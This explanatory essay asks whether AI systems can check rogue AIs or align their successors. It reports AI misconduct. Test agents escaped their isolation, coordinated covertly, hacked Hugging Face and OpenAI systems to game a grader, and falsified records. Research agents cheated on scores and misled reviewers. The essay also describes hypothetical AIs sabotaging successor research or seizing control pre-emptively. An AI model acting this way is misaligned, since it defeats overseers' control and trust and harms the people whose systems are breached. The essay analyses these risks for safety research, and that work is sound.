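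People worry about advanced AI because a very capable system could have almost any goal, and nobody knows how to give it the right one. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and protect itself. Salib points out that the same reasoning applies when the weaker party is an AI rather than humanity. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to intervene, the stronger AI destroys it.

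The paper-clip AI could give its successor the same goal, but that may not help. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, they compete for the same metal. If they share one score, they may still learn to value different things, because training rewards whatever tends to go along with success. Salib describes an AI that learned to collect keys and open chests in a setting with more chests than keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal, and its successor might come to value casting it. The first AI can't copy its real goals into its successor either, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret.

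Whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved system. Salib expects them in that order, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. So an AI of roughly human ability would see the danger and decline to improve itself, and progress would level off for a while. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, he adds, people would probably solve it soon too.

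Such an AI would also have a motive to stop people from building its successors. It would share our reasons for worrying about superintelligence, and it would also risk being retired, since companies tend to stop running obsolete models. Salib suggests that a few AIs might work together to corrupt research data, plant bugs, or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends.

A pause at human level would give people more time to solve alignment, though Salib acknowledges that they could waste it by going on to build superintelligence themselves. The pause would do little for people who already need rescuing. Of all possible successors, the earlier system has most reason to prevent the one they would most want, which would be loyal to them and able to defeat it. An AI that has stopped improving can also still be dangerous. Salib thinks the dangers from systems short of superintelligence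 could be on the order of nuclear war or pandemics.

If an AI can't block its successor, it may decide to act before the successor arrives. Suppose it expects a 90 per cent chance that people will replace it within the year, and it will achieve none of its goals if they do. Waiting then gives it at most a 10 per cent chance of achieving them, so trying to seize control immediately is the better option even if the attempt has only a 20 per cent chance of success. Announcing that a powerful defender is on its way might therefore provoke an attack.

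People could try to bargain with the earlier AI instead. If they could guarantee it 30 per cent of what it wants, perhaps by keeping it running in some limited role, it might prefer that to a 20 per cent chance of everything. But it would have little reason to believe them, because it couldn't enforce the deal once its successor was in place, and the successor would have to honour the deal too. Making a deal with one dangerous AI could also show the next one that threats work.

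### Can good AIs keep bad ones in check?

In January 2024, TIME's Billy Perrigo interviewed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who saw the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence as "preposterous". Perrigo asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI. LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take the bad ones down, as police and armies do.

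Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. LeCun answered that people in the United States can buy guns anywhere, yet the police still have a legal monopoly on force in most of the country. He seems not to have changed his mind since. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) introduces LeCun's keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week and says one of his points was that fears about AI are overblown.

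There is a good case for LeCun's optimism. Hardly anybody wants a catastrophe, so most of the world's money and computers should be available to the defenders. In the toy example, 1 per cent of the remaining computers was enough for the first year. People also don't have to rely on a single defender if many AIs from different makers watch one another, as in Turchin and colleagues' net of AIs.

But defenders with more resources can still fail when the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If better AI raises the defenders' success rate to 99.9 per cent per attempt, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. But if the same progress lets the attacker make 1,000 attempts, the chance of stopping them all is again about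 37 per cent.

Defenders also have advantages. They own the machines, and they don't have to stop every attack when the damage is repairable, as it usually is with stolen passwords but not with an engineered virus. LeCun's comparison with the police therefore works best for crimes that society can survive.

It also depends on somebody having a good AI. LeCun told Perrigo that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals. If that were reliably true, accidents would be rare, and the remaining danger would come from people who chose bad goals. But if the methods that failed on the escaped system also fail on the stronger one sent after it, the stronger system could be more dangerous than the one it defeated. It might also stay on as a guardian that nobody could remove. Perhaps AI systems could do the research needed to prevent this.

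Defenders might also make a deal with the attacker. Salib gives several reasons why AIs could find it easier to cooperate than people do. They might show one another their code, an exact copy could partly predict what its twin will do, and at first there might be very few of them. He argues from this that AIs could jointly hold back from building more capable systems, but the same advantages would help them cooperate against people. A later AI with its own aims could decide that sharing the world with the earlier one is better than risking a fight. Ten copies of one model watching each other would also give protection closer to that of one guard than ten, because they are likely to act alike.

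### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym, in which agents break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without free access to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

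The agents were trying to pass a test, not take anything over. Errors in the test had made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed that an automatic checker would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. An AI-run analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found signs of interest in the checker in 97 of them. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out.

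These agents did a good deal of harm without any drive to dominate, which LeCun rightly says such systems need not have. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

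OpenAI had several chances to notice. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier run of the same test, and investigators found agents using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to send messages.

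Nobody has explained why most of the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack had ended. If OpenAI's own systems did stop the coordinators, they seem to have done so by luck.

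Hugging Face was better prepared. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a monitoring system built on language models detected the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the company caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it.

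The defenders at Hugging Face also had a problem with permission. They first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. They then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. This is a point in favour of LeCun's support for open AI, although attackers can download the same models. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

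So the victim's AI helped catch AIs that belonged to somebody else. However, these attackers made little effort to hide from people. METR found that the agents often thought about getting past automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about escaping human notice. A system trying to survive would probably be much harder to catch.

The agents did very little to police one another. Of the 533 active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. It also found between three and six that considered alerting people, but none did. Some treated this as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Hardly any agents objected to the attack itself, though they could evidently hold one another to a rule. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private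 dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, or manipulating a person to get past security, and the first obeyed.

This test doesn't rule out a net of AIs, because nobody had told these agents to watch one another, they ran on just two models, and many had the same goal. A net designed for policing would need clear instructions, AIs from different makers and an easy way to call a human. OpenAI also says that the guardrails in its public products, which were switched off for this test, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

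The agents also didn't treat their successors as the rivals that Salib's argument might lead one to expect. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so that the newcomer could carry on. To get results that might help the group, others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. This is weak evidence against Salib, since a larger budget didn't make the newcomer more intelligent and the newcomer posed no threat to the old agent. But it suggests that an AI's goals won't always be as self-centred as he expects.

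On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Nobody had asked the second model to stop the first, so the incident didn't test whether it could. But it shows that a later system can continue an earlier one's work instead of stopping it.

The investigators faced a small version of the aligned-defender problem. They had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR admits that it would have been hard to tell whether the model was misleading them. Some of the evidence was also unreliable because the agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, though all the cases METR saw were small tests.

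### Stopping a rogue superintelligence before it exists

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think doom is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. MIRI's position is that people should stop a rogue superintelligence before it exists. A rogue system far better than people at planning would foresee their attempts to stop it, including by building a rival. Any rival strong enough to win would also have to be a superintelligence, so people who had just failed to align one would immediately have to align another while the first tried to prevent it.

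The best reply is that a rogue AI may not be a superintelligence when it escapes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a well-run company, but ordinary security measures still shut them out. If AI improves in many small steps, there may be years when rogue systems do real damage but slightly later ones can beat them. Defenders should prepare for that period. People also need a fallback in case a ban on superintelligence fails, because the ban would have to hold in every country for as long as the danger lasted.

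MIRI could accept all of this and still be right about superintelligence. Beating weak systems is little evidence that we could beat strong ones, and a run of easy victories might persuade developers that it is safe to build something stronger. In the toy example, a later system is most useful soon after the escape, when it needs only a small advantage. It makes sense to build defences against rogue systems that people could still beat, and to refuse to build any system that we could control only if a stronger one arrived in time.

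Even with weaker systems, acting early is easier. On 27 June, OpenAI could have ended the suspicious run and kept the test closed until it understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. By mid-July, Hugging Face was rebuilding compromised machines and replacing its credentials, and it still didn't know whose agents had broken in.

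## Could AI systems solve the control problem for their successors?

Sending a stronger AI after an escaped one means starting a fight that may do terrible damage. It would be better to keep dangerous systems from escaping, and AI might help with that too. Developers could have a system they already trust make its successor safe before anyone relies on it. That successor would do the same for the next system, and the chain could in principle continue to superintelligence.

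### Handing over step by step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a version of this plan before criticising it. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and their version goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build an AI system that can do practical safety research, such as writing code, running experiments and attacking other systems to find their weaknesses. They check that it isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own.
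2. Many copies of this system work with human researchers on aligning a slightly more capable successor.
3. The researchers combine all their evidence into one estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming.
4. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the successor to work, including on the safety of the system that will follow it.
5. People do less in each round. Once AI is better than they are at every part of the job, they hand over the main responsibility.

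The plan is attractive because nobody has to align something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Each system only has to align one slightly more capable than itself, and people mainly have to get the first system right. A developer could instead ask the first trusted system to design a safe superintelligence directly, but that would leave a much bigger gap in capability between the designer and its creation.

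There may be no particular day on which people hand the research over to AI systems. If AI agents finish thousands of research tasks a day, a person who has to approve every result can read very few of them, so that person can still stop the work but no longer knows when to.

### Keeping AI within the range people can handle

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this sort of work "AI for AI safety", which includes much more than alignment research. In his model, people can develop AI safely up to a certain level of capability, and everything below that level is the safety range. People lose control when the most capable systems exceed that level.

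Better AI systems are better at designing their successors, so capability may rise faster and faster. But people can also use AI for safety work, which extends the range of systems they can use safely. The stronger systems in that range can then do still more safety work. Carlsmith wants this second process either to outpace the first or to restrain it.

He counts three kinds of progress as safety work: learning to make more capable systems safe, judging more accurately how dangerous a system is, and getting better at holding back AI development. An AI could therefore help without doing any alignment research. It could fix software flaws before a rogue system exploits them, forecast the risks of a new model, or design ways for rival countries to check that each is keeping an agreement.

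If capability grows faster than the safety range, a head start for safety only delays the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety range reaches 20 per cent further than the best system today on some measure of capability. If capability doubles every four months and the safety range doubles every five, the best systems leave the range after about five months. If the range started at twice the best system's capability, they would leave it after 20 months. To keep them in the range for good, people have to speed up the safety work or slow capability until the range grows at least as fast as capability.

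Carlsmith thinks a slowdown would be most useful in what he calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems can greatly improve safety but can't take over, given the defences people have set up. Pausing earlier would leave people with weaker AI to help them use the time, which is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, while pausing later would mean working with systems that could overpower them. Carlsmith isn't sure we will get a sweet spot or could stay in it for long. He also admits that a developer who races towards dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last second deserves suspicion. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments would have had some practice.

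### When would it be safe to hand over?

The obvious standard for the AI is the people it would replace. Handing over their work makes the world safer only if the AI is better than they are at every part of the job and at least as trustworthy for as long as the job lasts. Human researchers aren't perfect either, since they want promotions and their colleagues' approval. But we know much more about how people go wrong than about how AI does, so an AI should have to pass stricter checks.

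It is easier to test whether an AI can do safety research than whether it can be trusted to do it. Developers could, for example, leave a recent year's safety research out of an AI's training data and see whether it rediscovers the results. But an AI that behaves well under supervision might be hiding its aims, or might be bad at unfamiliar problems.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed list of requirements in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). By deference he means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The systems must not be scheming, and they must stay open to correction by some group of people, who would still decide how Earth should be governed in the long run. They must also be good at work where nobody can tell them whether they are right, including deciding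 when to make AI more capable and when to wait. Meanwhile, they must deal with rival AI projects, terrorists and hostile states.

Greenblatt thinks scheming is a large part of the difficulty, but he mostly sets it aside as a problem for others to solve first. He would accept a gradual handover. If the AI were good at research but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system was ready.

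He argues for deferring to a system only slightly above the minimum capability needed, which he puts at about the level of the best human experts. A weaker system is less likely to be scheming, is easier to oversee, and does less damage if it is stolen or turns out to be hostile. It can also decide whether to defer to a stronger system, after much more thought than people would have time for.

Greenblatt argues that the slow part comes before the handover, which limits how much time a more capable system would save. Suppose people need three months to make deference safe, and the AI then has to do work that would take people five years. A system that works 20 times as fast as people would finish in another three months, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish in under four days. The faster system cuts the total from about six months to just over three, but only if the preparation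 still takes three months. If the faster system takes three months longer to make safe, the advantage disappears.

His advice assumes that developers can find this minimum level, and he is unsure what it is. Deference might require an AI that learns from as few examples as a top human expert. But an AI that learned so efficiently could study far more than any person could in a lifetime, and might soon be superhuman at most things. So even the least capable AI that people could safely defer to might already be capable enough to be dangerous.

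Greenblatt thinks deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better. But if people can't get more time, he thinks a rushed handover to a fairly weak system is probably the best option left.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each handover has a 95 per cent chance of going well, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance that ten in a row go well is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

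| Reliability of each handover | 5 handovers | 10 handovers | 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

A process that sounds reliable at each step can therefore be unreliable as a whole. Smaller steps should be safer, but more of them are needed. Twenty handovers that each have a 97.5 per cent chance of success are about as likely to all succeed as ten with a 95 per cent chance each. Splitting each step in two reduces the overall risk only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half.

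In the table, every handover is either a success or a disaster, but a system could also give its successor a small flaw that nobody notices. Suppose a sound system has a 1 per cent chance of failing outright at its handover and a 5 per cent chance of giving its successor such a flaw. A flawed system always passes the flaw on, and has a 20 per cent chance of failing outright at its own handover. The chance of getting through ten handovers without disaster then falls from 90 per cent to about 69 per cent. In more than a fifth of the cases that end well, the last system still has the flaw.

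If people and AI systems find and repair half of the flawed systems before each handover, the figure rises again, to about 85 per cent. This is why error correction matters so much to supporters of the plan. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. The chain would then tend to recover from small errors.

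In such a basin, later handovers would be safer than early ones. If the risk is 5 per cent at the first handover and halves each time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90 per cent, and adding more handovers hardly changes it. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and grows by a fifth each time, because the problem gets harder faster than the systems get better at it, the chance that all ten succeed is about 24 per cent. The first handover has a 95 per cent chance of success in both cases, so people would learn very little from its success about which case they were in.

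Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin is real, but unsure how hard it is to reach. He guesses that, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, the AI systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, though he puts a question mark after the figure. The estimate doesn't include the chance of a bad start. If managing the risks took ten equally risky handovers, each would have to be about 99 per cent reliable for the overall chance to be 90 per cent.

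Repairs take time and computing power too. Greenblatt calls this extra effort a tax on capability, and thinks it could be negligible or ten times the effort of making the systems more capable. If a company's systems needed three more months of safety work but the company was only two months ahead of its rivals, it would be a month short. Its AI would have to make up that month, perhaps by negotiating a slowdown or giving the rivals better safety methods.

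### AI researchers and a problem with a score

Nobody has measured how reliable a real handover is, but several experiments have tested whether AI can do the research that a handover would depend on.

One of them uses a problem from *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. A small AI model stands in for people, and a larger one for a system more intelligent than people. The small model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the larger model learns from these labels. If the larger model only copies the small one, it will be no better, but ideally it will do as well as if all the labels had been correct.

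Researchers score a training method by how much of the gap between these two results it recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the student would get 80 per cent after training on correct labels, a student that gets 75 per cent has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five more days they had recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000.

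The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They put in 800 hours between them, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. They could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues admit in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this made cheating worse. Some agents repeated an experiment with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

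The agents found other shortcuts. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task where the model had to predict whether a program worked, an agent ran the program instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. They would have been useless for supervising a superintelligence, because they avoided the problem the experiment was about.

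The honest methods didn't always work on other tasks. The best one recovered 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in coding, while the second best made coding worse. Anthropic then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its commercial models, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

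### Repairing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI systems the more practical research task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, flattery, seeking power and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

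For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, train a small model for about half an hour and send the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour. A method had to improve the results on all three to five tests for that failure, or its overall score was zero. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

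The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents hadn't been told about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held when another AI system questioned the models over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. Having several tests seems to have been essential, because when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

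Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures, in 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

But the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from every failure. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck made it look somewhat better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

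A fairer test of human advice gave agents the human ideas as starting points. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But in the April experiment, agents made much faster progress when people pointed each one in a different direction, even vaguely. The later agents could read a survey of earlier research before they started, which may have left less for people to add.

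Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The figure also excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

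In the part of the study closest to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's score on the behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent.

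This is encouraging, because a slightly weaker system did much of the work of aligning a stronger one. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also worked towards the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so a hidden aim that never showed up in it would have survived. The repaired model didn't go on to align its own successor, so the experiment can't show whether errors shrink or build up from one model to the next.

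### Research without a score

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for the conference.

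They rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were much like those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of the model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

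The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and human reviewers later made many of the same criticisms. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies on each system to correct the errors it inherits.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A different agent program might also have done better, although Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same faults. They call their results early evidence and plan to test newer models.

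Both this experiment and the main one by Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. The model was very good at finding ways to raise a score that people had designed but poor at deciding what would count as an answer, and aligning a successor requires both skills.

### Work that nobody can check

If an agent raises a model's score on an honesty test, the model may not have become more honest. That depends on how good the test is, which somebody still has to judge. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear standards of success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define one. The dangerous tasks are those that have no clear standard and that people also systematically misjudge.

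Estimating whether a successor is scheming is probably one of these. Developers can't release a possibly hostile superintelligence to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect signs and decide how much weight to give each. In other sciences, later experiments usually correct such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they were wrong for decades without great harm. A civilisation that wrongly trusts a superintelligence may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

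This can happen even if the agents aren't hostile. If they learn from human approval, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. And agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to skim it.

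Combining evidence from several studies is difficult even when each one is sound, because they can all fail for the same reason. If ten studies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a scheming system, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that they share a mistaken assumption that makes them all miss it, the chance that all ten fail rises to about 10 per cent. AI systems that do research are likely to share assumptions if they had the same training, and a flawed test that one of them invents will mislead every later agent that relies on it.

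Current systems already give false reports of their work. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but in alignment research they often won't know whether a solution exists.

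The bad papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were fairly harmless, since any expert could see that they were bad. The risk may grow as agents improve, because they could learn to write papers that experts accept before they learn to write correct ones.

There are two main replies. The first is that good judgement may carry over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Developers might train an AI to respond to new evidence as the best researchers do, without rewarding it for any particular conclusion, and then let it work for much longer than a person could. That might succeed, and people do something similar when they trust an expert because of her record. But people have long experience of which human skills go together, and nobody has that experience with AI. Developers also can't measure whether the AI's judgement has carried over unless they have a way to grade its work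 on the harder tasks.

The other reply is to divide a judgement into parts that people can check. In a "debate", for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until the dispute comes down to a single point, which a person then decides. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods are promising but incomplete. Some of the parts will still be matters of judgement, and the methods don't yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

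Researchers could at least test these ideas on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise AI on questions that experts can grade, or giving agents problems that researchers solved after the agents' training ended. If supervisors regularly accepted wrong answers in these tests, relying on the same methods for a chain of successors would be reckless.

### Are useful systems already dangerous?

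The leaders of MIRI, as Carlsmith understands them, think AI will be too unhelpful or too unsafe to rely on until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. They doubt that people can make that progress with their present abilities. People might first have to become more intelligent, for example through biological changes or brain implants, and that would require a long global pause. If this is right, people will already need a solution to alignment in order to use any system capable enough to align its successor.

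Events in 2026 give this view some support. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and it also failed at open-ended research in Kirgis and colleagues' second run. At least with its usual safeguards switched off, it could do serious damage before it could do the kind of research that deference requires.

But Carlsmith sets the limit at overpowering humanity, which is very different from breaking into a company. He replies that people can widen the sweet spot by improving their defences, and that AI can help. People can also use a system they don't trust for work they can check, as Anthropic and Chen and colleagues did. The plan can therefore start safely, though people will eventually need help with something they can't check. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on such a powerful tool before seriously trying to use it. He still considers restraint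 extremely important, especially if alignment turns out to be hard.

### Would safety research keep up?

Even safe and useful AI researchers might solve alignment problems too slowly. A company that wants a more capable model can measure its progress every day, but some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test. They worry that studying harder failures will require many long runs, so alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

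Greenblatt expects the balance to shift in favour of safety, because he thinks safety research depends more on thinking, and less on computing power, than capability research does. If so, safety research should benefit more when AI can supply much more of that thinking. This is plausible for theory, but much less so for the long experiments that Chen and colleagues have in mind.

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the idea that developers can build an expert "AI scientist", have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. He expects AI to improve unevenly and many companies in many countries to deploy it as it improves. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he argues, AI will already be doing dangerous jobs throughout society.

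He also doubts that there is one brilliant idea for an AI to discover. He compares AI safety to computer security, which relies on many imperfect layers of protection, some of which people have to build in advance. An AI that finds a flaw in a program is of little use if the maker has no secure way to send out a fix. People can also be slow to adopt a fix they know they need. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

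An AI scientist would itself be open to attack. It would have to read web pages and download other people's software, either of which could contain instructions meant to mislead it. So developers can't leave it to the AI scientist to work out how to protect AI from manipulation.

These arguments are strong against waiting for a single rescuer but weaker against relying on a gradual chain of AI systems. Carlsmith's plan doesn't need a sudden breakthrough, and he too wants AI to strengthen society's defences as it improves. Barak also wants AI to do a growing share of safety research. Instead of waiting, he proposes always devoting a fixed and sufficiently large fraction of computing power to safety, including research, monitoring and precautions.

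A fixed share has a practical advantage over a promise to switch to safety later, because outsiders could check now whether a company was keeping to it. It also makes safety work grow along with AI, but not necessarily fast enough. If each new generation needs more safety research in proportion to its capability than the one before, a share that is generous today will eventually be too small, and developers will have to raise it or slow down.

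## How could we tell whether a more capable helper means well?

A chain of AI systems is safe only if somebody can tell, before each handover, what the next system's true goals are. People would also need to know the true goals of a system they sent to stop an escaped AI, or of a civilisation that answered a call for help. In each case they have to find out before the helper has power, because they may be unable to take it back afterwards.

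### Four kinds of helper

An ally wants what the people relying on it want, so they gain when it becomes stronger.

A guardian is a helper that is kind but has different values from ours. It might care a lot about people's safety and little about their freedom, and so keep everybody healthy, comfortable and idle. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's suggestion that powerful AI could make people passive by spoiling them. You can't recognise a bad guardian just by whether it gives people what they ask for, because, as Christian points out, good caregivers also refuse requests when they think something else would be better for the person.

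A mercenary helper cooperates for as long as cooperation serves its own goals. This can last a long time, as it does between countries that trade without liking each other. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. People might make promoting human welfare its best way to get decimals. But if it later found that it could calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

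An indifferent or hostile helper values people only for the chance they give it to grow stronger. Indifference can be as deadly as hatred, since a system can kill people by taking the land and energy they live on, without wishing them harm.

All four may behave alike while they are weak or being watched. As Salib noted, almost any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself and gather resources, and Bostrom adds that it also gives the agent reason to keep that goal. As long as people can switch a system off or retrain it, behaving well is usually the best way for it to do all three. An ally fixes a software flaw because it wants people to be safe, a mercenary makes the same repair for the reward, and a hostile system makes it because people give more computers to systems that fix flaws.

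In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky borrows an analogy for this from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it and look after him. He can give the candidates a trial task but can't check references. Some candidates are saints, some are schemers, and others are sycophants, who want to please him now even if it harms him later. The sycophants may not be planning any betrayal, and he will probably like them best.

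### How much is a passed test worth?

Suppose a helper is equally likely to be trustworthy or a pretender that behaves well only to win trust. A trustworthy helper passes every test, while a pretender passes 98 per cent of the time. Out of 100 helpers, all 50 trustworthy ones pass the first test, and so do 49 of the 50 pretenders. A helper that passes therefore has a 50 in 99 chance of being trustworthy, or 50.5 per cent.

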